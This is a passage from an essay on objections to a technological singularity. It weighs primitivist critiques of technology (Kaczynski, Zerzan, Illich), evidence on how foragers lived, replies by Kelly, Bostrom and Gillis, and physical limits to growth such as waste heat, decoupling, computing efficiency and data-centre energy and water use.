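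Evidence about people who stop having to work is mixed. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the residents, with far more time to read, borrowed about half as many library books. But they were also poor and had not chosen to stop working. Swedish lottery winners are a better test of comfort without effort. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade. This counts against Kaczynski's claim that secure and leisured people usually become bored and demoralised. However, most winners keep working, so nobody knows how they would feel if they had nothing useful to do.

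### Radical monopoly

Illich's explanation requires no theory of human evolution. His *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) distinguishes an ordinary monopoly, in which one company controls a market, from a "radical monopoly", in which one type of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need, so that people can no longer meet it by themselves. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person could still drink water. But in Los Angeles, cars had made it practically impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle, whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets.

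Cars make walking less useful by changing the city. Engineers build highways through neighbourhoods, and shops and workplaces move to where drivers can reach them. People can still walk, but few places are close enough to reach on foot.

Illich had watched something similar happen to funerals in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had buried their own dead, with help only from a gravedigger and a priest. The first undertakers in the big cities struggled to find customers. During the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the coffin, the funeral service and the embalming. By the time Illich wrote, legislators were making undertakers' services compulsory.

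Illich thought people usually discover a radical monopoly too late. Many people who oppose cars still drive them, because they regard the harm from one more car as trivial. Once the roads exist, people forget how they managed before. Consumer campaigns can make matters worse, since safer cars encourage people to arrange more of their lives around driving. In *The Right to Useful Unemployment and Its Professional Enemies*, Illich called the result "modernized poverty", in which people have plenty of products but little power to act for themselves.

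Illich's argument applies to AI long before machines do everything better than people. Employers could set workloads that only people with AI can meet, and banks and public offices could stop dealing with anyone who lacks an AI agent. People would still be free to think for themselves, but relying on their own thinking would be impractical, as getting around on foot is in Los Angeles. A singularity would extend AI's monopoly to every kind of useful work.

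A radical monopoly can still be worth having. Piped water ended the daily trip to the well, and few people with taps want that option back. Illich approved of tools, such as the telephone, that people can use for their own purposes. His argument is a reason to ask, before everyone depends on a new tool, what it will make impossible, but it can't show that the loss outweighs the gain.

### How foragers lived

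Much of Zerzan's evidence comes from anthropologists who studied foragers in the twentieth century. The most influential was Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari. Over 28 days in 1964, Lee recorded daily activities at one camp and reported that adults spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Marshall Sahlins drew on this figure when he called foragers "the original affluent society", arguing that they had plenty because they wanted little.

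These hours did not include the work of turning the food into meals. In 1979 Lee published a fuller count, in hours per week:

| Work | Men | Women | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework, including preparing food | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The total is about two and a half times the figure for getting food, and it still leaves out child care.

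The anthropologist David Kaplan published a detailed attack on the affluence thesis in 2000. He pointed out that Sahlins had relied on a few weeks of observing small groups, and that anthropologists disagreed about what counts as work. Some foragers also work much longer. Ache men in Paraguay spent about seven hours a day getting and preparing food. Kaplan cited the demographer Nancy Howell, who had worked with the !Kung and described them as very thin and often hungry.

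Still, a 42-hour week compares well with that of many full-time employees in rich countries, who work almost as long before they start on the housework. Zerzan is also probably right that farming made people work harder. In 2019 Mark Dyble and his colleagues reported that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, not counting domestic chores, while those who mainly foraged worked about 20. But Zerzan goes too far when he tells Gizmodo that technological advances "have only meant MORE work". Workers in the industrial countries typically worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and now work between about 1,300 and 1,900.

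Child mortality is much stronger evidence against the primitivists. In 2013, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected estimates for recent foraging societies. On average, about 27% of children died in their first year and 49% died before adulthood. If each child's risk was independent of the others', parents of five children would have had about a 3% chance of seeing all five grow up. Volk and Atkinson's figures for historical societies, most of which farmed, were almost as bad, at 27% and 46%. Today about 4% of the world's children die before they are 15. Zerzan could therefore argue that ten thousand years of farming did little for children's survival, but vaccines, antibiotics and clean water have since greatly reduced child deaths.

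These deaths are also a problem for Kaczynski's argument. His manifesto says "primitive man" is ready to accept old age and death after meeting goals such as raising a family, but foragers often failed at this however hard they tried. Kaczynski says primitive people can bear disease stoically because nobody is to blame for it, but he offers no evidence that their grief was any lighter.

Foragers who survived childhood often reached old age, contrary to the popular belief that they were old at 30. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found in 2007 that adult foragers most commonly died at around 72, and that those who reached 45 could expect to live another 21 years. But about 36% of 15-year-olds died before 45, compared with about 5% in the United States.

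Zerzan's account of violence is the least accurate part of his case. He wrote that non-agricultural peoples "knew no organized violence". Archaeologists later found the skeletons of foragers who had died together about 10,000 years ago near Lake Turkana in Kenya. At least ten had apparently died from violence, although other researchers dispute some of the injuries. Zerzan also quotes Lee's remark that the !Kung hate fighting, but Lee had counted 22 killings among them in the fifty years from 1920. That is about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the American rate today. Murder was not rare among mobile foragers, although war may have been. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that most arose from personal disputes and more than half had a single killer and a single victim.

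Zerzan has much better evidence for equality. The !Kung and the Hadza eat most of their food soon after they get it, so nobody can build up a store and make others dependent on it. Anyone who dislikes a would-be leader can move to another camp. Lee described how !Kung hunters belittled one another's kills to stop successful men from becoming arrogant. The Gizmodo interviewer objected that every social species has a hierarchy, so early humans must have had one too. Lee's observation suggests that people have the impulse to dominate but some societies work hard to suppress it.

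Foragers who stored food were often less equal than those who didn't. On the north-west coast of North America, people who preserved large quantities of salmon had nobles and slaves. Zerzan blames this inequality on their tame dogs and small tobacco crop, but the more egalitarian !Kung hunters also kept dogs.

Kaczynski made several of these criticisms in "The Truth About Primitive Life", an essay in *The Road to Revolution*, drawing on the same anthropologists that primitivists rely on. Zerzan cites Colin Turnbull for the equality of men and women among the Mbuti of central Africa. Kaczynski quoted Turnbull's observation that the Mbuti considered a certain amount of wife-beating good, and expected the wife to fight back. He also insisted on counting all of the foragers' work. He thought the primitivists had invented a past to match modern left-wing values. He admired foragers for their independence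 and self-reliance.

Zerzan wanted forager life to have been easy, but Kaczynski's theory required it to have been hard. Under that theory, people who could feed themselves in two or three hours a day should have been as bored as idle aristocrats. Lee's fuller count of working hours therefore fits Kaczynski's theory better.

Some primitivists reply that freedom matters more than working hours. Expressive Egg, in *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life*, cites Benjamin Franklin's remark that colonists who had been captured by Native Americans and then ransomed by their friends became disgusted with civilisation and escaped back to the woods. Their choice is good evidence because they had lived both ways. But many of the communities they returned to grew maize, so people could evidently farm and still be freer than the colonists.

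### Zerzan and Istvan at Stanford

Zerzan and Istvan debated on 15 November 2014. Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a conclusion, but neither could question the other, and Zerzan said they were "shooting past each other". The fullest account of the debate is in Fifth Estate, an anarchist magazine.

Istvan asked the audience to imagine a world without vaccines, planes or any other science and technology. He said that technology had lengthened people's lives and connected them, and that humans are "in complete conflict" with nature. Zerzan called transhumanism an unhealthy fantasy. He said that foraging bands had been mostly peaceful, equal and robust, and that mass society had since destroyed community. He cited mass shootings as evidence of alienation, and thought mainstream culture could not explain them without condemning itself.

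Fifth Estate reports that after his concession on happiness and community, Istvan predicted that future technology would overcome happiness, along with mass shootings. The student magazine Stanford Politics also published a hostile article on his performance, but it does not mention the concession. The evidence for the concession therefore comes from a single unfriendly source.

It is still believable because it fits the column Istvan published before the debate, in which he wrote that human brains and bodies "were not made for so much radical technology". He proposed changing them. That is consistent, but it gives people who want to stay human no reason to welcome the singularity.

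Istvan was right about child survival, and Zerzan was largely right about equality. Istvan's main example was the village in Vanuatu where little more than half the children grew up, a proportion close to Volk and Atkinson's average. He used it to argue that a return to primitive life would be a "desperate and exhausting quest of survival". But villagers in the mountains of Vanuatu live mainly by gardening, so the example is better evidence about life without modern medicine than about foraging.

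In his Stanford Politics article, the student Truman Chen accused Istvan of presenting a false choice between all technology and none. Zerzan presented the same choice when he told Gizmodo that "it all must go". Foraging, however, could feed only a small fraction of today's population. Anyone who wants vaccines but not brain implants, as Bill McKibben does in *Enough*, disagrees with both Istvan and Zerzan.

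A questioner asked Istvan how transhumanists would deal with the gap between rich and poor. He answered that robotic hearts cost $200,000, so the rich would get them first, which he was not happy about. He wanted a democratic system that would supply them to everyone, but admitted that this might be politically impossible. He added that the people running Google seemed "a lot nicer" than the Rockefellers. A person whose heart depends on the kindness of a company's owners has lost the kind of control that Kaczynski and Illich cared about.

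### Whether more choices mean more freedom

On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly accepts that Kaczynski's observations contain some truth, while condemning the murders. He agrees that technology forms a connected whole with tendencies of its own, but argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that it gives people more choices than it takes away.

Kelly suggests that Mozart might never have discovered his talent if he had been born before anyone invented keyboard instruments, and he thinks many children alive now are waiting for tools that nobody has invented yet. Kelly grants that Kaczynski could do as he liked from hour to hour in his cabin, but says he had few kinds of life to choose from. Kelly argues that a much larger range of choices offers more freedom, even if each choice leaves people less latitude. He points to the millions who leave villages for crowded cities as evidence that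 most people agree.

Migration is evidence for Kelly's argument that technology gives people more choices, although many migrants could no longer make a living on the land. The argument is weaker against Illich, because a new choice can remove an old one. A driver in Los Angeles can reach more places than a villager but may not be able to walk to work. Kelly can reply that people have gained more choices than they have lost, and for most people alive today he is probably right.

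Kelly measures freedom by the number of choices people have. Kaczynski wanted people to control the things their lives depend on, and thousands of careers and hobbies do not give them that control. His manifesto already concedes that modern people can do as they please "as long as it is unimportant". To answer him, Kelly would have to show that the new choices include some power over food, safety and the direction of society. Superhuman AI could increase the number of careers and hobbies while reducing that power.

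### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if the singularity went as well as possible. He imagines a "solved world", with good government and technology as advanced as it can be. Machines would do all the paid work, and people might also lose their reasons for effort outside work. They might stop exercising if a pill kept them just as fit, or stop studying if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. Parents might wonder whether a robot could look after their children better. Bostrom therefore accepts much of Kaczynski's premise, agreeing that most ordinary reasons for making an effort would disappear.

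He thinks such a life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and alter their brains if they got bored. They could spend their time on beautiful or interesting things, and do some activities for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of dropping the ball into the hole by hand.

Some purposes would not be artificial, because they depend on who does the work. If your friend wants you to cook dinner yourself, a robot cannot do it for you, however well it cooks. Bostrom thinks that traditions, promises and loyalty to the dead could create many such purposes.

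Chess offers some evidence that people can find purpose in activities that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet the game has become more popular. Players can care about winning without being the best in the world. But they also have jobs and families, so chess does not have to be their only source of purpose.

Kaczynski would call golf and chess surrogate activities. He also argues in the manifesto that people who need autonomy would not value a purpose that society gave them the opportunity to pursue, because they would still be "on a leash". Altering the brain to remove boredom is close to what he feared when he wrote of people being reduced to engineered products.

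The friend's dinner is a better answer, because Kaczynski counts love as a real goal. People would still need one another's attention and loyalty even if they needed nothing else. Machines might become more attractive friends, and these needs might not fill a life, but the needs answer his objection by his own standard. When Bostrom appeals to pleasure and beautiful experiences, he uses a different standard, arguing that a life can be excellent with much less purpose. He also assumes good government, so he does not address Kaczynski's fear that people would have no power over whoever ran the solved world.

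### Freedom as having more means

William Gillis read Zerzan as a boy growing up in poverty and began to break with the primitivist movement while taking part in the 1999 Seattle protests. In *A Quick and Dirty Critique of Primitivist & Anti-Civ Thought*, Gillis (2015) bases his case for more options on a broad definition of technology as any means of doing something, including language and ballet exercises. By this definition, nobody can reject all technology without rejecting the freedom to act.

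Zerzan could accept this definition and still object to any means that requires mines, factories and experts. In answer to that objection, Gillis agrees that highways and the fossil-fuel industry are rigid, and that rigid systems help some people keep power over others. He wants to remove any infrastructure that denies people a say in how they live. But he does not think advanced technology has to be rigid. Engineers developed general-purpose computers, for example, partly to escape machines that could do only one thing.

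Gillis also disputes the idea that only people and institutions can take away freedom. Illness and hunger restrict what someone can do, so he finds it absurd to say that nature cannot oppress anyone. In his earlier theses, he argued that following a role in nature is no better a moral excuse than following orders. So even if humans evolved to forage, that alone gives nobody a reason to do it. Kaczynski can still maintain that people suffer when they live very differently from their ancestors, because that is a psychological claim that evidence could support or refute.

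Of the three replies, Gillis's comes closest to answering the objection about freedom. Kelly counts how many choices people have. Gillis also asks whether they can change the systems that offer those choices, which was Illich's concern. By that standard, an AI model that people can run and modify on their own computers adds to their freedom. A model they can reach only through a company's data centre may make them more capable, but the company can alter or withdraw it without their consent. Gillis would therefore find a singularity controlled by a few companies as unacceptable as Zerzan would.

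Gillis offers less to someone who fears a life without purpose. Having more ways to act is useful to people who already have something they want to do, but Kaczynski worried that machines would leave people with nothing that needed their effort.

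## Whether growth can continue within physical limits

A singularity would need energy, metals and land. Environmentalists have argued for more than fifty years that the world economy cannot keep using more of these. If they are right, the growth that Kurzweil and Altman expect will end, perhaps in a collapse, but it might not end soon enough to prevent a singularity.

### Overshoot and collapse

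The best-known version of the argument is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, links population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Growth in the model is driven by two feedback loops, in which a larger population has more children and greater industrial output allows more factories to be built.

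The standard run assumes that people go on behaving as they had since 1900. Industry grows until it has used up the resources that are easy to extract, and then has to spend ever more of its capital on mines and wells. Eventually it cannot replace worn-out machinery. Industry shrinks, and so does farming, which depends on it for fertiliser and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as deaths increase.

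The modellers then added technology. When they doubled the resources, pollution stopped growth instead. When they also assumed recycling and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world ran out of farmland. When they doubled crop yields as well, industry grew until it produced four times as much, which cancelled out the pollution controls. Even with perfect birth control added, growth ended before 2100.

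The model overshoots its limits because harm takes time to appear. The book's example is the insecticide DDT. If farmers had begun to phase it out in 1970, the level in fish would still have risen for 11 years and would not have returned to its 1970 value until 1995. How far a society overshoots depends on how fast it is growing. Suppose a pollutant takes 20 years to do visible harm and emissions grow with the economy. At 2.3% growth, yearly emissions will have risen by 58% by then. At 30%, a rate that some economists think AI could produce, they will have risen 190-fold. AI might predict the harm earlier, but governments would then have to act during a boom, before the harm was visible.

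The book said that none of its runs was a prediction, though critics often treat the standard run as one that failed. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-growth* that this run showed no scarcity before the 2010s. The Australian researcher Graham Turner found in 2008 and 2012 that the standard run matched the data better than the other scenarios he tested.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, got a different result with a later version of the model. Two scenarios fit the observed data most closely. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes unprecedented technological progress, and welfare declines only moderately. She explains in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that the two hardly differ until after 2020. A good fit up to 2019 is therefore weak evidence of collapse, just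 as one cannot tell an exponential curve from a logistic one using early data.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match about fifty years of data. Their version still shows a collapse, beginning between 2024 and 2030 as resources run out, though none had begun by late 2026. They warn against relying on the timing, and they used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution and fossil fuels to represent all non-renewable resources. One of their fitted values also implies a labour force larger than the working-age population.

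In Herrington's technological scenario, decline occurs because new technology becomes so expensive that it takes money from farming, health and education. If AI made invention much cheaper, that decline might not happen. Running World3 cannot settle the question, because the modellers choose the cost of technology beforehand.

### Space settlements and nanotechnology

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, agreed that industry was damaging the Earth and proposed moving industry into space. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he described pairs of rotating cylinders, each about four miles wide and 16 miles long, with soil, rivers and sunlight inside. The first settlement would be smaller, with 10,000 people and a mass of 500,000 tons, 98% of it from the Moon. He thought that this settlement would cost about as much as the Apollo programme and that nearly all industry could leave the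 Earth within a century.

O'Neill's earliest date for that settlement was 1988. Nobody has built one, and the International Space Station usually houses seven people. His plan also works much better with slow growth. He calculated that the asteroids could support 20,000 times the 1974 population, enough for 500 years at the growth rate of the time, just under 2% a year. If demand grew by 30% a year, the same resources would last 38 years.

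In a chapter on limits in *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, complained that *The Limits to Growth* had tried to describe the limits to resources without first examining the limits to technology. He reports that Mihajlo Mesarovic, who had built a similar model, said when asked in 1981 that neither he nor his colleagues had allowed for even one breakthrough as important as electric power or computers.

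Drexler expected machines that assemble things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, to collect solar energy cleanly and open up the solar system. But he thought that heat would set "a firm limit" to industry on Earth. Even in space, he wrote, unlimited exponential growth "remains a fantasy", because settlers cannot travel faster than light. He therefore accepted the environmentalists' main premise, that growth has physical limits, but disagreed with them about how far away those limits are.

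### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), a comment in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Tom Murphy works out what this means for growth. The Earth's temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

S + P = 4πR²σT⁴

*S* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 122,000 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). *P* is the heat from human energy use, now about 20 TW. *R* is the Earth's radius and σ is a physical constant. *T* is the temperature at which the planet radiates, about 255 kelvin (K). Greenhouse gases keep the surface 33 degrees warmer than that.

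Temperature therefore rises with the fourth root of the total heat, so a small percentage increase in heat raises the temperature by only a quarter of that percentage. One degree is about 0.4% of 255 K, so warming the Earth by 1 K takes about 1.6% more heat. That is some 1,900 TW, or 96 times today's energy use.

Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical average and amounts to a tenfold increase each century. The last column below uses 30% a year, and some economists call growth above that rate explosive.

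| What energy use would do | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm the Earth by 1 K through heat alone | 96 | 201 | 17 |
| Equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,100 | 383 | 33 |
| Equal the Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,345 | 117 |

By the second row, the average surface temperature would be about 63 °C. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. If feedbacks worked as they do for carbon dioxide, they would roughly triple the warming, so the first degree would take only a third as much heat. Because growth is exponential, this would bring the date forward by only about 48 years at 2.3% annual growth and four years at 30%.

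Murphy uses the calculation to show that energy use cannot keep growing at familiar rates for more than a few centuries. He thinks it will probably peak long before people heat the planet this way, perhaps within decades. He also notes that greenhouse gases now contribute about ten times as much to the Earth's heat imbalance as waste heat does. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* adds waste heat to an economic model and finds that growth lasts only if people do something about the heat.

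### Explosive growth

Because the heat limit is two centuries away, it matters to a forecast of a singularity in 2045 only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

In standard economic models, a shortage of workers holds back growth. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output might rise by about a third. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would also double the workforce, and output would double. Some of that output could pay for research that made every machine more productive. Output would then more than double, and each doubling would take less time than the last, extending Good's feedback loop to the whole economy.

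In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He considered it plausible this century if AI could replace human workers. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed to earlier accelerations, estimating that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry.

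Other economists expect bottlenecks. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back the rest of the economy. If AI made software almost free but builders still took years to finish a power station, the slow construction would limit growth. William Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near.

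An economy growing 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. If energy use grew at the same rate, its heat alone would warm the Earth by a degree within 17 years. So the more closely a growth forecast resembles a singularity, the sooner heat would end that growth on Earth. Proponents can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the energy could come from sunlight, that each unit of energy could produce more value, or that growth could continue beyond the planet.

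### Solar power

Capturing sunlight that already reaches the Earth adds little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A solar panel turns part of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a kettle or a computer instead. *The Limits to Growth* recognised this exception in 1972.

The exception is only partial, because solar panels are often darker than the surface they cover. If pale desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 25 units out of every 100 and supplies about 20 as electricity. A nuclear power station releases more heat, about 60 units, to supply the same amount of electricity. The heat limit therefore applies mainly to fission, fusion and fossil fuels. It also applies to satellites that beam power to the ground, because they collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

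Kurzweil's argument that growth can continue relies mainly on solar power. In 2011 he said solar power was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs, which would take until 2027. By 2024 it had doubled about five times and supplied roughly 7% of the world's electricity. This growth was very fast but far behind his forecast.

Solar power also needs land. Panels that convert 20% of sunlight and cover a tenth of the world's land, about the area of all cropland, would supply roughly 550 TW, or 27 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about 146 years if it grew 2.3% a year, and in about 13 years if it grew 30% a year. A solar-powered economy on Earth could therefore run out of acceptable places for panels before a fusion-powered one had warmed the planet by a degree.

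### Decoupling

In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani describes a long dispute, often between natural scientists who emphasise finite resources and economists who expect better productivity and substitutes to ease the constraint. The economists' answer depends on decoupling, or economic growth without a matching rise in resource use or pollution. Decoupling is relative if resource use rises more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows.

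If energy use stayed fixed, growth of 3% a year would require each joule to produce about a third more value every decade. Growth of 30% a year would require each joule to produce about 14 times as much. In Murphy's data, value per joule rose by only 1.1% a year, or about 12% a decade.

The best evidence for decoupling concerns carbon dioxide. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, assigns the emissions from making goods to the countries that consume the goods. It found that 43 countries, with more than 46% of world output, cut their emissions between 2015 and 2023 while their economies grew. *Many countries have decoupled economic growth from CO₂ emissions* (Ritchie, 2021) also found that rich countries were not simply moving their emissions abroad. World emissions have still continued to rise.

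The record on materials is much worse. Kallis and colleagues report that recent reviews found no evidence of sustained absolute decoupling of economic output from material use. One reason is the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when greater efficiency makes something cheaper. Estimates of the rebound for energy in the United States, Britain and some other European countries range from 78% to 101%. At those rates, an improvement that should save 10 units of energy saves about two at best.

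In an article on Bergensia, researchers who studied more than 100 countries over 50 years write that 25 of them, including Britain, appear to have cut their material use while their economies grew, though the researchers consider some such claims inflated. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence*, which uses data on 105 countries from 1970 to 2022, examines cherry-picking and other biases that can exaggerate such success. The choice of period matters because recessions also reduce consumption. Kallis and colleagues note that many of the countries that cut emissions between 2005 and 2015 were growing unusually slowly.

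None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 30%. Success in cutting carbon dioxide emissions is also a poor guide to heat, because a country that replaces coal with nuclear power emits less carbon dioxide but still releases heat.

Murphy argues that decoupling must eventually fail. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources and their use stops growing. If the whole economy grows tenfold in a century, the physical share falls from 50% to 5%, and after another century to 0.5%. Food and energy would become almost free, even though their supply was fixed and everyone needed them. Murphy considers this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. At 30% annual growth, the physical share would fall to 5% in under nine years.

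Cheap food is less absurd than Murphy suggests. People can eat only so much, so once there is enough for everyone, rising incomes need not drive up its price. Demand for electricity is different in an economy run by AI, because the owners of AI systems could nearly always use more. His argument is therefore more convincing about a singularity than about the human economy he had in mind.

### More efficient computing

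Proponents can reply that most of the growth will be in computing, which is becoming far more efficient. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that this has a limit too. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit for each arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. But an operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip still uses about 250,000 times the minimum. If computing grew by 30% a year with power use fixed, it would reach the limit in about 47 years.

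Engineers may reach a limit much earlier. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that today's type of chip could become only about 200 times more efficient, which would take 20 years at the same rate of improvement. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by running every step reversibly, so Landauer's limit is not a strict limit on computing. But reversible computers save energy by running slowly, and they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

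These limits apply to the energy used by each operation. A better algorithm can get the same result with fewer operations, and nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

### Expansion into space

A data centre in orbit has an advantage over a satellite that beams power to Earth, because it can radiate nearly all of its heat into space and send down only its results.

Several companies are pursuing data centres in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, with two test satellites due by early 2027, and the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

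Orbit has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre there must radiate its heat into space. At 27 °C an ideal radiator loses about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. It would also need about three square kilometres of solar panels. Elon Musk wrote in February 2026 that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. At that pace, the satellites would take two centuries to match the power the world uses now.

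Faster construction would run into Drexler's objection about the speed of light. Settlers who spread out in all directions at that speed can reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time since they left:

V ∝ t³, so V grows at a rate of 3/t

After a century this is 3% a year, and after a thousand years it is 0.3%. At 30% growth, people would need the Sun's entire output within 117 years, and they could not reach new stars nearly fast enough to keep growing at that rate. Expanding into space could therefore prolong explosive growth by decades, or gradual growth by many centuries. It could also spare the Earth some pollution, as O'Neill hoped, if the launches did not cause too much of their own.

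### A ceiling on growth is not a barrier to superintelligence

These limits restrict how large an economy can become, but a superintelligence might not need a large one. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so great intelligence does not inherently take much power, although today's computers are far less efficient. An intelligence explosion that took 100 gigawatts, about twice what all the world's data centres use now, would account for half a percent of the world's energy use. Its heat would warm the Earth by about a twenty-thousandth of a degree.

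If machines designed their successors mainly by improving algorithms, energy use might hardly rise. An intelligence explosion could then finish within a few years, far below every limit in the table. Shortages of chips, electricity or money might still delay it, but AI companies can often get the chips and electricity they need by outbidding other buyers.

A distant limit is no evidence that progress towards it will be fast. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that nanotechnology leaves room for great advances. But he guesses that in the 27 years after Drexler's book, the world came only 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology, that progress did not speed up, and that one to three centuries remained.

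Objectors who want to prevent a singularity therefore cannot rely on physical limits to stop it. Drexler thought that people found the idea of nearby limits comforting because, if nature was going to halt the technology race, nobody would have to control it. This is unfair to the many environmentalists who campaign for controls, but it is a good criticism of anyone who dismisses superhuman AI because growth cannot last for ever.

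### Unlimited energy or planned reduction

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the idea of limits to growth. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) includes "sustainability", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth" among the names of a campaign that he says has demoralised society for six decades. He wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000.

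Americans use over nine kilowatts each. A thousand times that for 8.3 billion people is about 77,000 TW, or more than 60% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The heat limit applies in full to fission and fusion, Andreessen's preferred sources. Without feedbacks, this much heat would warm the planet by about 33 °C. The first half of his proposal, bringing everyone up to American levels, is far more reasonable because it would add only about 0.03 °C through heat alone. He could drop the factor of 1,000 and still argue that poor countries need much more energy.

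Advocates of degrowth are more worried about limits that people have already passed. Kallis and colleagues write that human activity exceeds six of nine "planetary boundaries", thresholds scientists have proposed for pressures such as carbon emissions, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. They also argue that extra income adds less to wellbeing as countries get richer. They want rich countries to cut the less necessary and more damaging kinds of production and expand beneficial ones. They expect output to fall as a result, but that is not their goal.

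The case for degrowth does not depend on Murphy's calculation, so it would hold even if engineers solved the heat problem. Kallis and colleagues admit, however, that the politics of such a transition remain an open question. Degrowth also would not necessarily prevent a singularity. A country could fly less, build less and eat less meat, and still spend half a percent of its energy on developing superhuman AI. Its planners would have to decide to give up AI too, and they would need a stronger reason than AI's share of the world's energy.

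## AI's use of energy and water, and its promised environmental benefits

AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity and water, but that share is growing fast, and a few places bear much of the burden. Defenders of rapid AI development usually answer that a single query uses almost no electricity or water and that AI will prevent far more pollution than it causes.

### Electricity and emissions

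The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, and puts their share of world demand at 1.5%. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the IEA's April 2026 report, gives a projection of 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of demand. In November the agency raised the projection to roughly 1,000 TWh, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

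These totals include email, films and bank records as well as AI. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that electricity use will triple by 2030 in data centres built for AI and rise 40% in conventional ones. For the total to grow from 485 to 950 TWh at those rates, the AI centres must have used about 170 TWh in 2025, which is 35% of the data centre total and roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. By 2030 their share of the data centre total would be just over half. The market research firm Gartner similarly expects AI servers to take 31% of data centre electricity in 2026. Both figures are approximate because conventional centres also run some AI.

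Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They therefore accounted for between 7% and 8% of that year's growth in demand, about five times their share of total demand.

In *AI and climate change*, the IEA attributed about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to data centres' electricity use, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. This figure excludes emissions from backup generators and from making chips and constructing buildings. Kitson reports that the IEA expects the emissions from electricity use to rise 70% by 2030. Electricity use would roughly double, so emissions per unit of electricity would have to fall about 15%. The IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States by then, and coal to supply nearly half of AI centres'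 electricity in China. In the European Union, renewables would supply about 70% of data centres' electricity.

### Water, materials and local pollution

In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, and that this could rise to 1,200 billion by 2030. About a quarter of the water they now consume cools the buildings, power stations use most of the rest, and chip factories use a little. People withdraw about 7,000 times as much fresh water each year as data centres now consume, mainly for farming.

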